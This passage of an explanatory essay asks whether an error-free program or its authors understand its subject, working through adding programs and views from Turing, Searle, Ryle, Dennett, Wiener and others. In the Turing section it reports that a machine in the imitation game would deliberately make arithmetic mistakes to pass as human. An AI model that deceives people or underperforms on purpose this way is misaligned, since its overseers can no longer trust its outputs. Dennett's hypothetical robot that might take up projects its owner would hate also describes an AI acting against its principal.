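# Does a program that makes no errors understand its subject, or do only its authors?

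## What the question asks

Many computer programs make no errors on some kinds of problems. An adding machine gives the right total for any two numbers that fit its display, and a well-made noughts-and-crosses program never loses. When a person does that well in a subject, most people conclude that the person understands it. Philosophers, and more recently computer scientists, have argued for decades over whether the same is true of a program. Some think the program understands its subject, while others think only the people who made it do, just as a reader of a good textbook credits the author with understanding and not the paper. Others think that correct answers alone don't settle the question, or that neither the program nor its makers need to understand the subject.

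People disagree partly about how programs work and partly about what "understand" means. Adding small whole numbers illustrates both disagreements, and nobody disputes the sums.

### Three programs that add

Imagine three programs, each of which adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 999.

One program is a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible input with its output. Each of the two numbers can take 1,000 values, so the list has 1,000,000 entries. Given 478 + 256, the program finds the entry for that pair and prints 734, without doing any arithmetic.

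Another program follows the school method of carrying. To add 478 and 256, it starts with the ones, where 8 and 6 make 14, so it writes 4 and carries 1. In the tens column, 7, 5 and the carried 1 make 13, so it writes 3 and carries 1 again. In the hundreds, 4, 2 and 1 make 7. The program stores only what to write and what to carry for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which comes to 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases.

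The remaining program is a trained model. Instead of writing rules for it, its makers set up a network of adjustable numbers, fed it sums with their answers, and ran a procedure that changed the numbers little by little until the outputs were right. Suppose it now gets all million pairs right.

An examiner who typed in all million questions would get the same answers from the table, the carrying program and the trained adder, and could not tell them apart except perhaps by how long each took. All three have error-free performance, meaning that they give the correct output for every input in a stated class of problems. So if one of them understands addition and another does not, their performance on that class cannot reveal the difference.

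A question from outside the class does separate them. The table has no entry for 1,000 + 1, and to cover numbers up to 9,999 its authors would have to supply 100,000,000 entries, 99 million of them new. The carrying program needs no new cases, since it uses the same 200 for every column. If its author made it stop after three columns, only that instruction has to change. We can't infer from a perfect record up to 999 whether the trained adder will get 1,000 + 1 right, because training may have left something like a table inside it, something like carrying, or a mixture. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) make a similar point in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* about the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. They argue that the training task reveals little about how a model manages to perform it.

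The question is who understands addition in each case: the program, its authors, both or neither. "Authors" here means the people whose decisions fix what a program does. The carrying program has a clear author, who wrote down the 200 cases and the order of the columns and presumably knew why carrying works. The table's authors may have known much less, since they could have copied a million totals out of a book. It is unclear who the trained adder's authors are, because engineers chose the network and the examples, but nobody chose the final values of the numbers inside it.

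So far, "correct" has meant "equal to the sum", a standard that comes from outside the programs. A specification is a statement of what a program should output, and an output that doesn't match it is an error. Suppose an adder prints 000 for 999 + 1. The same program has made an error if the specification is "print the sum", but its output is correct if the specification is "print the last three digits of the sum", which is how a three-digit mileage counter behaves.

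Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, tell a similar story about a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. Its owners ship it to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and size because American mints struck it from quarter stock. The machine accepts the new coins unaltered, but a US quarter now counts as a slug, and accepting one is an error. The machine is the same, but people's purpose for it has changed. Calling a program error-free therefore assumes somebody's specification, even when, as with addition, it is so familiar that nobody thinks to state it.

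### Three senses of "understand"

Right answers are good evidence that a person understands a subject. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the questions an examiner could ask about a concept, but according to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, and well-chosen questions catch those misunderstandings. A program can pass an addition test by memorising a million totals, which no schoolchild does, so the inference from right answers to understanding needs re-examining when a program takes the test. We also need to ask what "understanding" means, because the word covers at least three things that people usually have together.

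Understanding as ability means being able to handle a domain's problems correctly, including new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen before. Whether a program has this ability depends largely on how broadly the domain is defined. The lookup table already contains every sum up to 999, but nearly every problem in addition as a whole is new to it.

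Understanding of reasons means grasping why the correct answers are correct. Pupils can do much of their schoolwork without it. In *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, the mathematics educator Skemp (1976) describes a child who has missed a lesson and learns from the teacher that the area of a rectangle is length times breadth. The child does the whole exercise correctly and would protest, "Look; I've got all these answers right," if anyone denied that he understood. Skemp grants that he does understand in the child's sense of the word. Skemp's own sense requires knowing both what to do and why, and he calls what the child has "rules without reasons". Pupils who know only the rule can go wrong when a question does not quite fit it. Some who had to find the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards answered 300 square centimetres, explaining that area is always in square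 centimetres. A boy who had learnt where to put the decimal point when multiplying used the same rule for division, and made 4.8 ÷ 0.6 come to 0.08 instead of 8.

A child adding 876 and 359 by carrying will reach the last column and recite "one and eight and three is twelve", although the digits stand for one hundred, eight hundred and three hundred. *The harmful effects of algorithms . . . in primary arithmetic* argues that the method reinforces young children's habit of treating every digit as ones. Whether the method harms children is contested, but the recitation is a fair description of the carrying program, which uses the same 200 cases in every column. Someone who understands how the numbers are related can use other methods. Education Week (2025) gives the example of 99 + 67, which a pupil can solve by moving one from the 67 to the 99 and adding 100 and 66.

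Understanding meaning is knowing what the symbols one uses stand for. Nigel Richards, a Scrabble player from New Zealand, won the French-language world championship in 2015 after some weeks of memorising the French Scrabble dictionary. He did not speak French, and WGBH's *Winner of French Scrabble Title Does Not Speak French* (2015) quotes a friend as saying of the words that he "won't know what they mean". Nine years later Richards won the Spanish title the same way, losing one game out of 24, as ABC News' *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world* reports. The runner-up, who does speak Spanish, won 18. Richards surely understands Scrabble in every sense, since a valid word in the game is simply a word on the list, but he does not understand French or Spanish.

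Ability, reasons and meaning also separate in other ordinary cases. Chicken-sexers, who sort chicks into male and female, can be right without being able to say how they know, so they have ability without reasons. A person can explain why a ten moves over to the next column and still get a long shopping bill wrong, so they have reasons without much ability. People who could neither explain nor fix an overheating engine usually still know what "the engine is overheating" means, so they have meaning without reasons or ability. Reasons without meaning are harder to find, though a logic student who can show why one string of uninterpreted symbols follows from another comes close.

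Brain injury can separate arithmetical abilities more sharply than daily life does. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with a language disorder who did very badly at recalling sums from memory but was excellent at working them out from other sums, for example by turning 99 + 67 into 100 + 66. One study in the review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* found the opposite pattern in people with Alzheimer's disease, who had kept their multiplication facts but recalled arithmetical rules less well. Other studies in the review had different results, so this pattern doesn't hold for the disease in general. Still, these findings suggest that the contrast between a stored table and a rule also exists within human arithmetic.

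### Understanding and knowing

Philosophers of knowledge draw a related distinction between understanding and merely knowing that something is so. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses the case of a child who learns from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows the cause but may not be able to explain how wiring starts fires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many textbook facts but understands very little. Knowledge can come in isolated pieces, but on most accounts understanding involves seeing how the pieces connect and being able to use those connections.

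The philosopher Alison Hills has spelled out what that something is. On her account, a person who understands why a claim is true can follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when given the conclusion. They must also be able to do the last two in similar cases, which makes six abilities in all. The three adding programs print only totals, so they never use most of these abilities, however many totals they get right.

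Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is more than knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, reports that philosophers of science generally treat it as a kind of knowledge, while nearly every leading epistemologist who has considered the matter denies this. Grimm sides with the philosophers of science. There is wider agreement that understanding comes in degrees. A pupil's explanation of why the Earth orbits the Sun may satisfy a primary-school teacher but not a panel of astronomers, and as Wei points out, the pupil understands no less in front of the panel. So the right answer to "does it understand?" may sometimes be "a little". Wei also describes a line of thought on which understanding is compression, meaning that one has a compact representation from which one can recover many facts, instead of a long list of them. By that measure, 200 cases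 show more understanding than a million entries, although nothing in the 200 cases explains why a carried 1 is worth ten.

### What the numerals are about

Understanding meaning raises a further difficulty, which philosophers call intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief that it will rain is about rain. The term comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at, and has no special connection with intending to do things.

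Beliefs and written sentences are both about things. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of the sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". Its ink marks are about Napoleon because of their role in a language used by people who have beliefs about him and want to communicate them. This is derived intentionality, which is aboutness that a thing has only because someone uses or interprets it that way. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on anyone else's use or interpretation. Many philosophers think that human thoughts have it, since a belief about Napoleon does not seem to need anyone to interpret it.

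The numerals that an adding program prints look much more like the ink than like the belief. We can change what they stand for without changing the program. Suppose each numeral stands for a power of two, so that "3" means 2 × 2 × 2, which is 8, and "4" means 16. Given 3 and 4, the program prints 7, which now means 128, and 128 is 8 × 16. The same program with the same outputs is multiplying powers of two, also without error. Its outputs fit both readings equally well, and the people who use it choose between them.

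A printed sentence understands nothing, and its intentionality is derived, meaning that it is about something only because people use it that way. If a program's symbols are about things only in this way, it is hard to see how the program could understand what they mean. Dennett and Haugeland describe how naturally this thought extends to every machine. If a computer contains an encyclopedia and answers typed questions, a naive user may feel that there is someone in there, but on this view the computer is still a tool, and its answers are about things only because of the people it serves. They call this theme persuasive but say it is not really an argument. Some philosophers, including Dennett, go further and reject the distinction between original and derived intentionality, for people as well as for machines.

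### The possible answers

These are the main positions on who understands when a program makes no errors:

- The program does, because dealing correctly with the problems of a domain is all that understanding it amounts to.
- Only the authors do, and the program passes on the results of their understanding as a printed book of sums would.
- Running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the answers, which is the conclusion of the Chinese room argument that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980.
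- It depends on how the program produces its answers, so that the carrying program might understand addition where the table does not.
- Possibly nobody does, since a program can be right when no one, its authors included, grasps why.
- Both do, in different senses, if for example the program has the ability and its authors have the reasons and the meaning.
- Understanding is something that people attribute to one another, and may attribute to machines, because doing so helps them predict behaviour, and on this view, which van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend, the thing to ask is when the attribution is useful.

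## The view that reliable performance is understanding

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that understanding a subject just is being able to deal correctly with whatever comes up in it. They think we should judge machines as a teacher judges a pupil who may have learnt an answer by heart. The teacher asks more questions, and if the pupil keeps answering correctly and can follow the subject in directions the teacher had not planned, the teacher stops suspecting this. On this view, once we agree that a system can do all this, there is no further question about whether it understands.

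### Turing's test

The mathematician Alan Turing gave this way of thinking its best-known form. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. He offers this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he calls too meaningless to discuss. Typing hides looks and voices, but the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and a sum.

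In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing describes an imitation game in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the reply 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing does not remark on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. A program that made no errors in sums could therefore lose the game. To win, it must keep up a sensible conversation on any subject the interrogator picks.

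Turing expected people to object that a machine cannot think unless it is conscious. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon, had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. Turing replies that if we could be sure a machine thinks only by being that machine, we could each be sure only of our own thinking. In practice, he says, we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He adds that oral examiners already use a version of his game to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it like a parrot.

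Turing imagines an oral examination of a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance". Turing thinks this description fits a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but not one that can defend its choice of words.

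Turing accepted that consciousness is mysterious but thought we could answer his question without solving the mystery. He also thought a machine could think and still do badly in the imitation game, because its way of thinking might be very different from ours.

The Turing test has a weak point in its reliance on an interrogator's judgment. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block describes a two-hundred-line program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might print "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program privately. Whether a machine thinks surely doesn't depend on how gullible people are, so Block removes the judge. In his version, a system has conversational intelligence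 if it is disposed to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", including remarks nobody makes.

Block rejects even this version, because he can imagine a machine that takes all its replies from a stored list. But he grants that the standard objections to defining mental states by behaviour do not refute it. One is that a good actor can behave as if in pain without being in pain. It is much harder to see how a system with no intelligence could perfectly pretend to have some. For example, someone who pretends to speak French by answering every French question sensibly does speak French.

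### An ability and not an inner event

Many people resist this conclusion because they think understanding happens in the mind and correct behaviour is its outward sign. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that this picture leads to an endless regress. Suppose a chess move is intelligent only if the player first considered the right maxim. Players can also consider maxims intelligently or stupidly, since they might call to mind one that has nothing to do with the position. Considering a maxim intelligently would then require an earlier intelligent act of considering, and that would require another, so nobody could ever begin.

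Ryle judges a performance by the ability behind it. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by luck or skill, we look at his other shots, what he does when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and the advice he gives his neighbour. A drunkard who makes one brilliant chess move fails this check, because most of his other moves break the rules or have no point, and he cannot explain the good one. We can judge both men without knowing what they were thinking at the time.

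Julia Tanney's introduction to the 2009 edition of *The Concept of Mind* draws parallels between Ryle and the later Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that "understand" is closely related to "can". A pupil watching a teacher write out a series of numbers may suddenly feel that he has got it, and a formula may even come to mind, but if he then cannot continue the series, he had not understood it. Wittgenstein also imagines a pupil who learns to add two each time and passes every test, but starts adding four beyond the numbers tested, believing that he is going on in the same way. This example is a problem for the view that a run of right answers proves understanding. It is less of a problem for the view that understanding is the ability itself, because that ability has to cover cases the teacher never tested.

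Michael Dummett, a philosopher of language, applied a similar idea to speakers. In a passage from 1976 that Block quotes, Dummett imagines a Martian who learns a human language, and a robot that behaves in just the ways that are essential to speaking one. He thinks we could ascribe to either implicit knowledge of how the language's words get their meaning, "with as much right as to a human speaker", however different they are inside. Block sees some truth in this. If we had traded with Martians for years and enjoyed their films, and psychologists then discovered that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours, he thinks it would be mere chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent.

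Heck (2006), in *Reason and Language*, reports that Dummett later gave up one part of his position, the idea that using language is a purely practical ability, after the philosopher John McDowell criticised it for leaving out the rational side of speech. People choose what to say, so others can ask for their reasons, which they could not do for an involuntary cough. If a professor's letter of recommendation mentions only that a student is punctual and has excellent penmanship, readers work out his real opinion by asking why he wrote only that.

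Defenders of the robot can reply that speakers' behavior includes choosing words for reasons and justifying those choices, as with Turing's sonnet-writing machine. But Heck also argues that a mature speaker's understanding consists, roughly, in consciously knowing what sentences mean. This is harder for them to accommodate, because conscious knowledge is the kind of inner state that Ryle hoped to do without.

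### Beliefs for thermostats

Daniel Dennett, who rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, decides when to ascribe beliefs by taking what he calls the intentional stance. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. If this reliably predicts its behaviour, then in Dennett's view it has beliefs in the only sense that matters. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from its code, but it is far quicker to assume that it wants to win and look for its best move. The method works particularly well for a program that makes few errors, because it seldom chooses badly.

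The computer scientist John McCarthy applied this kind of reasoning to much simpler machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he holds that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He ascribes to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no beliefs to it about unrelated matters, such as who won the battle of Waterloo. McCarthy admits that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he is partly trying to provoke.

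McCarthy's own heating system is a better example. When it was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether one thermostat mistakenly believed the rooms were cold, or whether another mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Talk of beliefs and attempts helped him describe what might have gone wrong.

Yet McCarthy sees no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold". He thinks understanding probably involves knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which one can deduce answers to questions, and a thermostat deduces nothing. He also prefers definitions of belief that refer to a system's internal states, not only its behaviour, because politeness may stop him from saying that someone is thick-headed even if he thinks so. He therefore only partly agrees with people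 who think that performance is all that matters.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thinks the thermostat example refutes the theory behind it. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. He argues that if this distinction depended on the observer, anyone could choose to treat hurricanes as mental. McCarthy's rules answer part of this, because he prefers to ascribe only the beliefs needed to explain what a thing does. He therefore ascribes none to stones, and finds it hard to ascribe any to cars, although cars are more complex than thermostats. But his rules give people who share Searle's conviction that a thermostat obviously has no beliefs little reason to change their minds.

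### The argument from other people

A better argument starts from how we judge one another's understanding. We rightly credit a colleague with understanding tax law because she gives good advice, spots mistakes and handles odd cases well, though we have never inspected her understanding directly. If a machine did all this equally well, we would have the same kind of evidence about it, and we would need a reason to refuse it the same credit.

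Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do. Evidence of understanding is different from understanding, just as a cough can be evidence of an infection but can also occur without one. Searle believes that a program could likewise produce all the right outputs without understanding anything, and his Chinese room argument is meant to prove it.

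The distinction is sound, and it counts against anyone who equates understanding with outputs. It counts less against the argument that outputs are evidence of understanding, because a doctor still needs a reason to ignore a cough. Searle himself accepts that behaviour is strong evidence. He says it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to accept that a robot had intentionality if its behaviour were indistinguishable from ours over a large range and we knew nothing more about it. He would stop attributing intentionality to it on learning that it runs a formal program, one that handles symbols only by their shapes. He also thinks that for the robot we have only its behaviour as evidence, whereas we have two reasons to credit apes and dogs with mental states. We cannot make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that their bodies are made of similar stuff to ours.

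Examiners also know how people usually go wrong, but a machine might reach the right answers by an unfamiliar method and then fail where no person would. That is a good reason to ask a machine more questions than we would ask a person, but not to disregard its answers.

Ryle would not accept Searle's description of what we ascribe to people. Searle assumes that we infer from what people do to some further state that causes it. Ryle compares this to inferring the positions of the levers in a signal-box from the railway signals, but notes that we can at least visit a signal-box. If following other people meant guessing at hidden causes that nobody could ever check, no spectator would ever have had any idea what a chess player was trying to do. For Ryle, to say that someone understands is to describe what that person can do. If he is right, the answer to Searle's question about what we are ascribing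 favours the performance view. Ordinary human cases do little to settle the disagreement, because in people the ability and the conscious grasp nearly always occur together.

### Sums below 1,000 and conversation about anything

The case for the performance view depends heavily on which problems the program solves. A lookup table can hold every sum of two whole numbers below 1,000, so a perfect record on those sums is weak evidence of any wider ability.

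In open-ended conversation, however, nobody could write out all the answers in advance. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words. Even if only one in a billion were a sensible question, there would be 10²¹ questions, and a good reply also depends on what the speakers have said before. So if a real system can answer whatever people ask, it must be working out at least some of its replies. Block's imaginary machine is still logically possible, but nobody could build it.

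Conversation also tests more kinds of understanding. An examiner can ask why a carried 1 is worth ten, ask for the explanation again in simpler words, or propose a faulty method and see whether the system objects. Responding well takes most of the abilities that Alison Hills requires for understanding why something is true. Conversation tests understanding of meaning too. A few questions in French would have shown that Nigel Richards, the Scrabble champion, did not understand the language.

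An error is much harder to define in conversation than in addition, which has a specification that everyone accepts. Block supposes, only for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply without relying on the notion of intelligence, and he doubts that anyone can. So the performance view is most plausible where "makes no errors" has the least definite meaning, and it seems hardest to apply to programs that clearly make no errors, such as calculators.

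A defender can still agree with Searle that an adding machine doesn't understand addition, but on the grounds that it performs too few of the relevant tasks, not that it lacks consciousness. Ryle distinguishes simple dispositions, such as the brittleness of glass, from dispositions that people can exercise in endlessly different ways. He says that to show her heroine's particular kind of pride, Jane Austen had to describe what she did, said and felt in a thousand different situations. Understanding addition is more like that pride than like brittleness. People who understand addition can total a column, but they can also notice that a bill looks too high, tell whether a problem calls for adding or multiplying, find a shortcut for 99 + 67, and help a pupil who forgot to carry. The calculator can only total the column.

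This reply commits the defender to two further claims. The first is that a perfect record on a narrow class of problems is not enough for understanding, because range also matters. The second is that a machine that did every task on a suitably long list would understand addition, and one that did half of them would presumably understand it to some degree.

Ryle asks for more than a wide range of correct performances. He points out that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we do not call them intelligent. We keep that word, he says, for "the persons responsible for their performances". In his view, an intelligent performer applies standards as well as meeting them, and is ready to notice lapses, correct them and learn from other people's examples. A defender can treat these as further abilities to test, although a program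 that never errs has no lapses of its own, so an examiner would have to give it someone else's mistakes to correct.

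## The view that the understanding belongs to the program's authors

Most of us would praise the maker of Ryle's clock for its good timekeeping and the trainer of his seal for its tricks, not the clock or the seal. Many people think about programs the same way. They say that if an adding machine never gets a sum wrong, that is because its designers understood addition and built it to match. Searle takes this line when he says that whatever intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it. Block says something similar about his imaginary machine with the stored list of replies, but not about programmed machines in general.

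On this view, the program does not understand its subject, but its authors do. Most arguments for the view support only the first claim, and several of the replies dispute the second.

### Lovelace's engine and Turing's surprises

The best-known statement of the view comes from Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she translated an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, and added her own notes. In the last note she warns readers not to exaggerate the machine's powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow a piece of mathematical analysis but could not discover truths before we did.

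The same note sets out the steps by which the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers. Lovelace had told Babbage in a letter that she wanted an example of something the engine could work out before any person had done so. So she thought that authors must know the method but need not know the answers in advance, since the engine does the calculation. The carrying program from the first section fits this description, since its author need never have added 478 and 256.

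Turing discussed Lovelace's remark in his 1950 paper. He answered the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be sure their own original work did not come from what their teachers taught them. Another complaint was that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often, largely because he worked out too hastily what they would do.

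Turing also gives a better reason, which doesn't depend on his having been careless. People wrongly assume that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it grasps the fact. A person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without knowing whether White can force a win. In the same way, authors can understand every instruction in a program and still not understand much of what it does when it runs. That weakens the claim that the authors have all the understanding, but it gives no reason to think the machine has any.

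### The checkers program that beat its programmer

In the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the popular saying that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was the checkers (draughts) programs developed at IBM.

A simple game-playing program can score each possible move by measuring a few factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, multiplying each by a fixed weight, and adding the results. Suppose the weights are 3 for each piece gained and 1 for each extra square opened up. A move that wins one piece scores 3 and a move that opens four squares scores 4, so the program opens the squares. A learning program also reviews the games it has played and changes the weights to those that best match the games won. If it raises the weight for a piece to 5, it will take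 the piece instead. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were clearly better at checkers than their programmers.

Wiener concludes that this kind of programming tends to "remove from the mind of the designer and operator an effective understanding" of many of the machine's steps. The word "effective" matters because he accepts that we may in principle work out sooner or later what any machine of ours is doing, but thinks this may come long after the machine has finished. He explicitly excludes games such as noughts and crosses, which have a complete theory, so his worry does not apply to an error-free program for such a game. The checkers programs did make errors, and they were clumsy in the endgame because most of them used the same strategy throughout.

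Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned, replied in *Science* four months later. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argues that any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer laid down. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as their machines.

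Samuel and Wiener were partly arguing about different things. Samuel was right about the program's purpose, since he chose the aim of winning and wrote the rule for changing the weights. Wiener's claim was about understanding, and a person can start a process without knowing why its results are good. A programmer whose program beats him has presumably missed something about checkers that its weights reflect. Samuel could answer that the program did only arithmetic and that he had supplied the ideas. That would support his claim to understand the method, but not the moves that beat him.

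Samuel (1981) still holds this view. Commenting on an earlier paper of Wiener's, he describes Wiener's later fears of automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and objects to people who blame the computer for human failings. But he agrees with Wiener's 1952 remark that the dangers of machines are those of our own stupidity in material form. For Samuel, a program's authors get the blame for its mistakes as well as the credit for its successes.

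In *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1967) discusses the slogan that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. He calls it perfectly true in one sense, the sense in which houses are "nothing but" arrangements of building materials, and absolutely false in another.

Minsky's simplest example is a short program for square roots, which he credits to Newton. It starts with a guess of 1, divides the input by the guess, and averages the guess and the result to get the next guess. It stops when the square of the guess is within 0.001 of the input. For an input of 9, the guesses run 1, 5, 3.4, 3.024 and 3.0001. Each step is clear, but it takes mathematics to show that the guesses always close in on the root. Until somebody has done that mathematics, Minsky says, we should think of the program as expressing "a useful but poorly understood idea".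 A programmer could copy these steps from a book, get the right answers, and understand square roots no better than before.

Larger programs are harder for their authors to predict. Minsky describes a question-answering program by Bertram Raphael that had to decide whether "has" meant "owns" or "has as a part". If a user had said that a chain is part of a bicycle, the program interpreted "the power-saw has a chain" as a statement about parts. If the user had also said that John owns a chain, the evidence supported both meanings, and the program asked the user to rephrase "the cuckoo-clock has a chain". Minsky compares this part of the program to a small court that weighs evidence. A large program may contain many such parts that call on one another, and the person who wrote their rules may have only a sketchy idea of when each will be used.

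Minsky expected several people to work on the same program, each adding pieces of advice to fix the failures they had seen. The program might keep improving while none of them understood all of it. He says the real trouble with the slogan is that "there isn't any one programmer." Someone who credits the authors could reply that the team understands the program between them. But understanding a subject usually involves seeing how its parts connect, and nobody on Minsky's team can see those connections.

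### Symbols that mean nothing to the machine

The philosopher Fred Dretske was more interested in what machines lack than in what programmers know. Dennett quotes the central passages of Dretske's *Machines and the Mental* (1985) in his essay *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988). Dretske says that he lacks much specialised knowledge and skill, but nothing he needs to count as a rational agent, whereas even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential. In his view, they process symbols but have no access to what the symbols represent. He argues that a symbol's meaning is irrelevant to what the machine is doing with it unless that meaning is independent of our purposes.

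The adding program illustrates his point. Given 3 and 4, it prints 7 whether its users read the numerals in the ordinary way or as powers of two, with "4" meaning 16. Changing what the numerals mean changes nothing in the machine, so their meaning cannot explain what it does. Meaning can explain what a person does, since a nurse who read the "4" on a chart as 16 would give a different dose.

Dretske therefore thinks a good deal depends on whether a calculator really adds. If it does, he writes, "then the barriers between mind and machine have been breached", and he sees no reason they should not eventually come down altogether. In the abstract of a later paper, *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he denies that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense, because a symbol carries information only if it matters to whatever is handling it. The philosopher Larry Hauser, in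 *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, finds this kind of position ironic. People once took calculation to be one of the higher abilities that set us above the animals, but now that machines calculate, critics deny them minds because they lack feelings and sense perception. Hauser has a point about the history, but it does not answer Dretske, whose objection is about meaning.

A doorbell's ring is supposed to mean that someone is at the door only because people installed the bell for that purpose. Dretske argues that an internal state can acquire such a function through learning, without anyone assigning it. Through repeated exposure to its surroundings, an animal can develop a state whose function is to signal a certain kind of thing. He conceded in a letter to Dennett that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality in the same way, though it could not have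 any when it was first made. His argument therefore applies much more clearly to a hand-written carrying program than to a machine that learns.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's theory needs a sharp line between the period of learning, when a state's meaning is still forming, and the period afterwards, when the state can be wrong. Many trained models have something like this line, because their engineers stop adjusting the parameters before releasing them. But those engineers also chose what the model would learn to get right, so Dretske might still say that they had assigned its job.

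Dennett thinks the approach goes wrong earlier, in the step from "other people designed it" to "its meanings are not its own". He asks us to imagine someone who wants to see the 25th century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The sleeper can't rely on friends or descendants to look after the capsule for four hundred years, so he builds a giant robot to carry it around. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make its own plans and bargain with rival robots. It also has to track its own internal states and be able to report on them. Dennett thinks it would probably do very well in Turing's test and might take up projects its owner would have hated.

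If anything designed by others has only derived meaning, the robot never really plans or decides anything. But Dennett points out that we are in much the same position. On the biologist Richard Dawkins's account, animals are survival machines that natural selection built for the benefit of their genes. So if the robot's meanings derive only from the sleeper, ours derive from our genes.

Dennett raises the obvious objection that genes don't mean anything, so nothing could get its meaning from them. He answers that natural selection has no foresight but does favour designs for reasons. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, and that is enough to give a heart a function that it can fail to perform.

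When a frog snaps at a lead pellet, its eye may have wrongly signalled a fly, or rightly signalled a small dark moving thing. Dennett accepts that, on this view, if what we know of the eye's function supports both readings equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct, and that the same goes for human thoughts. Many philosophers, including Dretske and Searle, cannot accept that about their own thoughts.

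They also have a reply that doesn't rest on intuition. Original intentionality only has to be independent of anyone else's use or interpretation, and natural selection is not a person. Our thoughts can therefore have original intentionality even though natural selection produced them, whereas a calculator's numerals continue to depend on their users for their meaning. This reply works well for calculators but is much less convincing for the robot, whose only user has been asleep for centuries. So Dennett has shown that having been designed does not by itself rule out understanding, but that is not enough for a calculator to qualify.

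### Knowledge that the program text leaves out

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gives the best case for the other half of the view, that the authors do understand. He argues that programmers mainly produce a "theory" rather than a program, by which he means their own knowledge of how the program deals with some part of the world. In Ryle's sense of the word, which Naur adopts, people who have a theory can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

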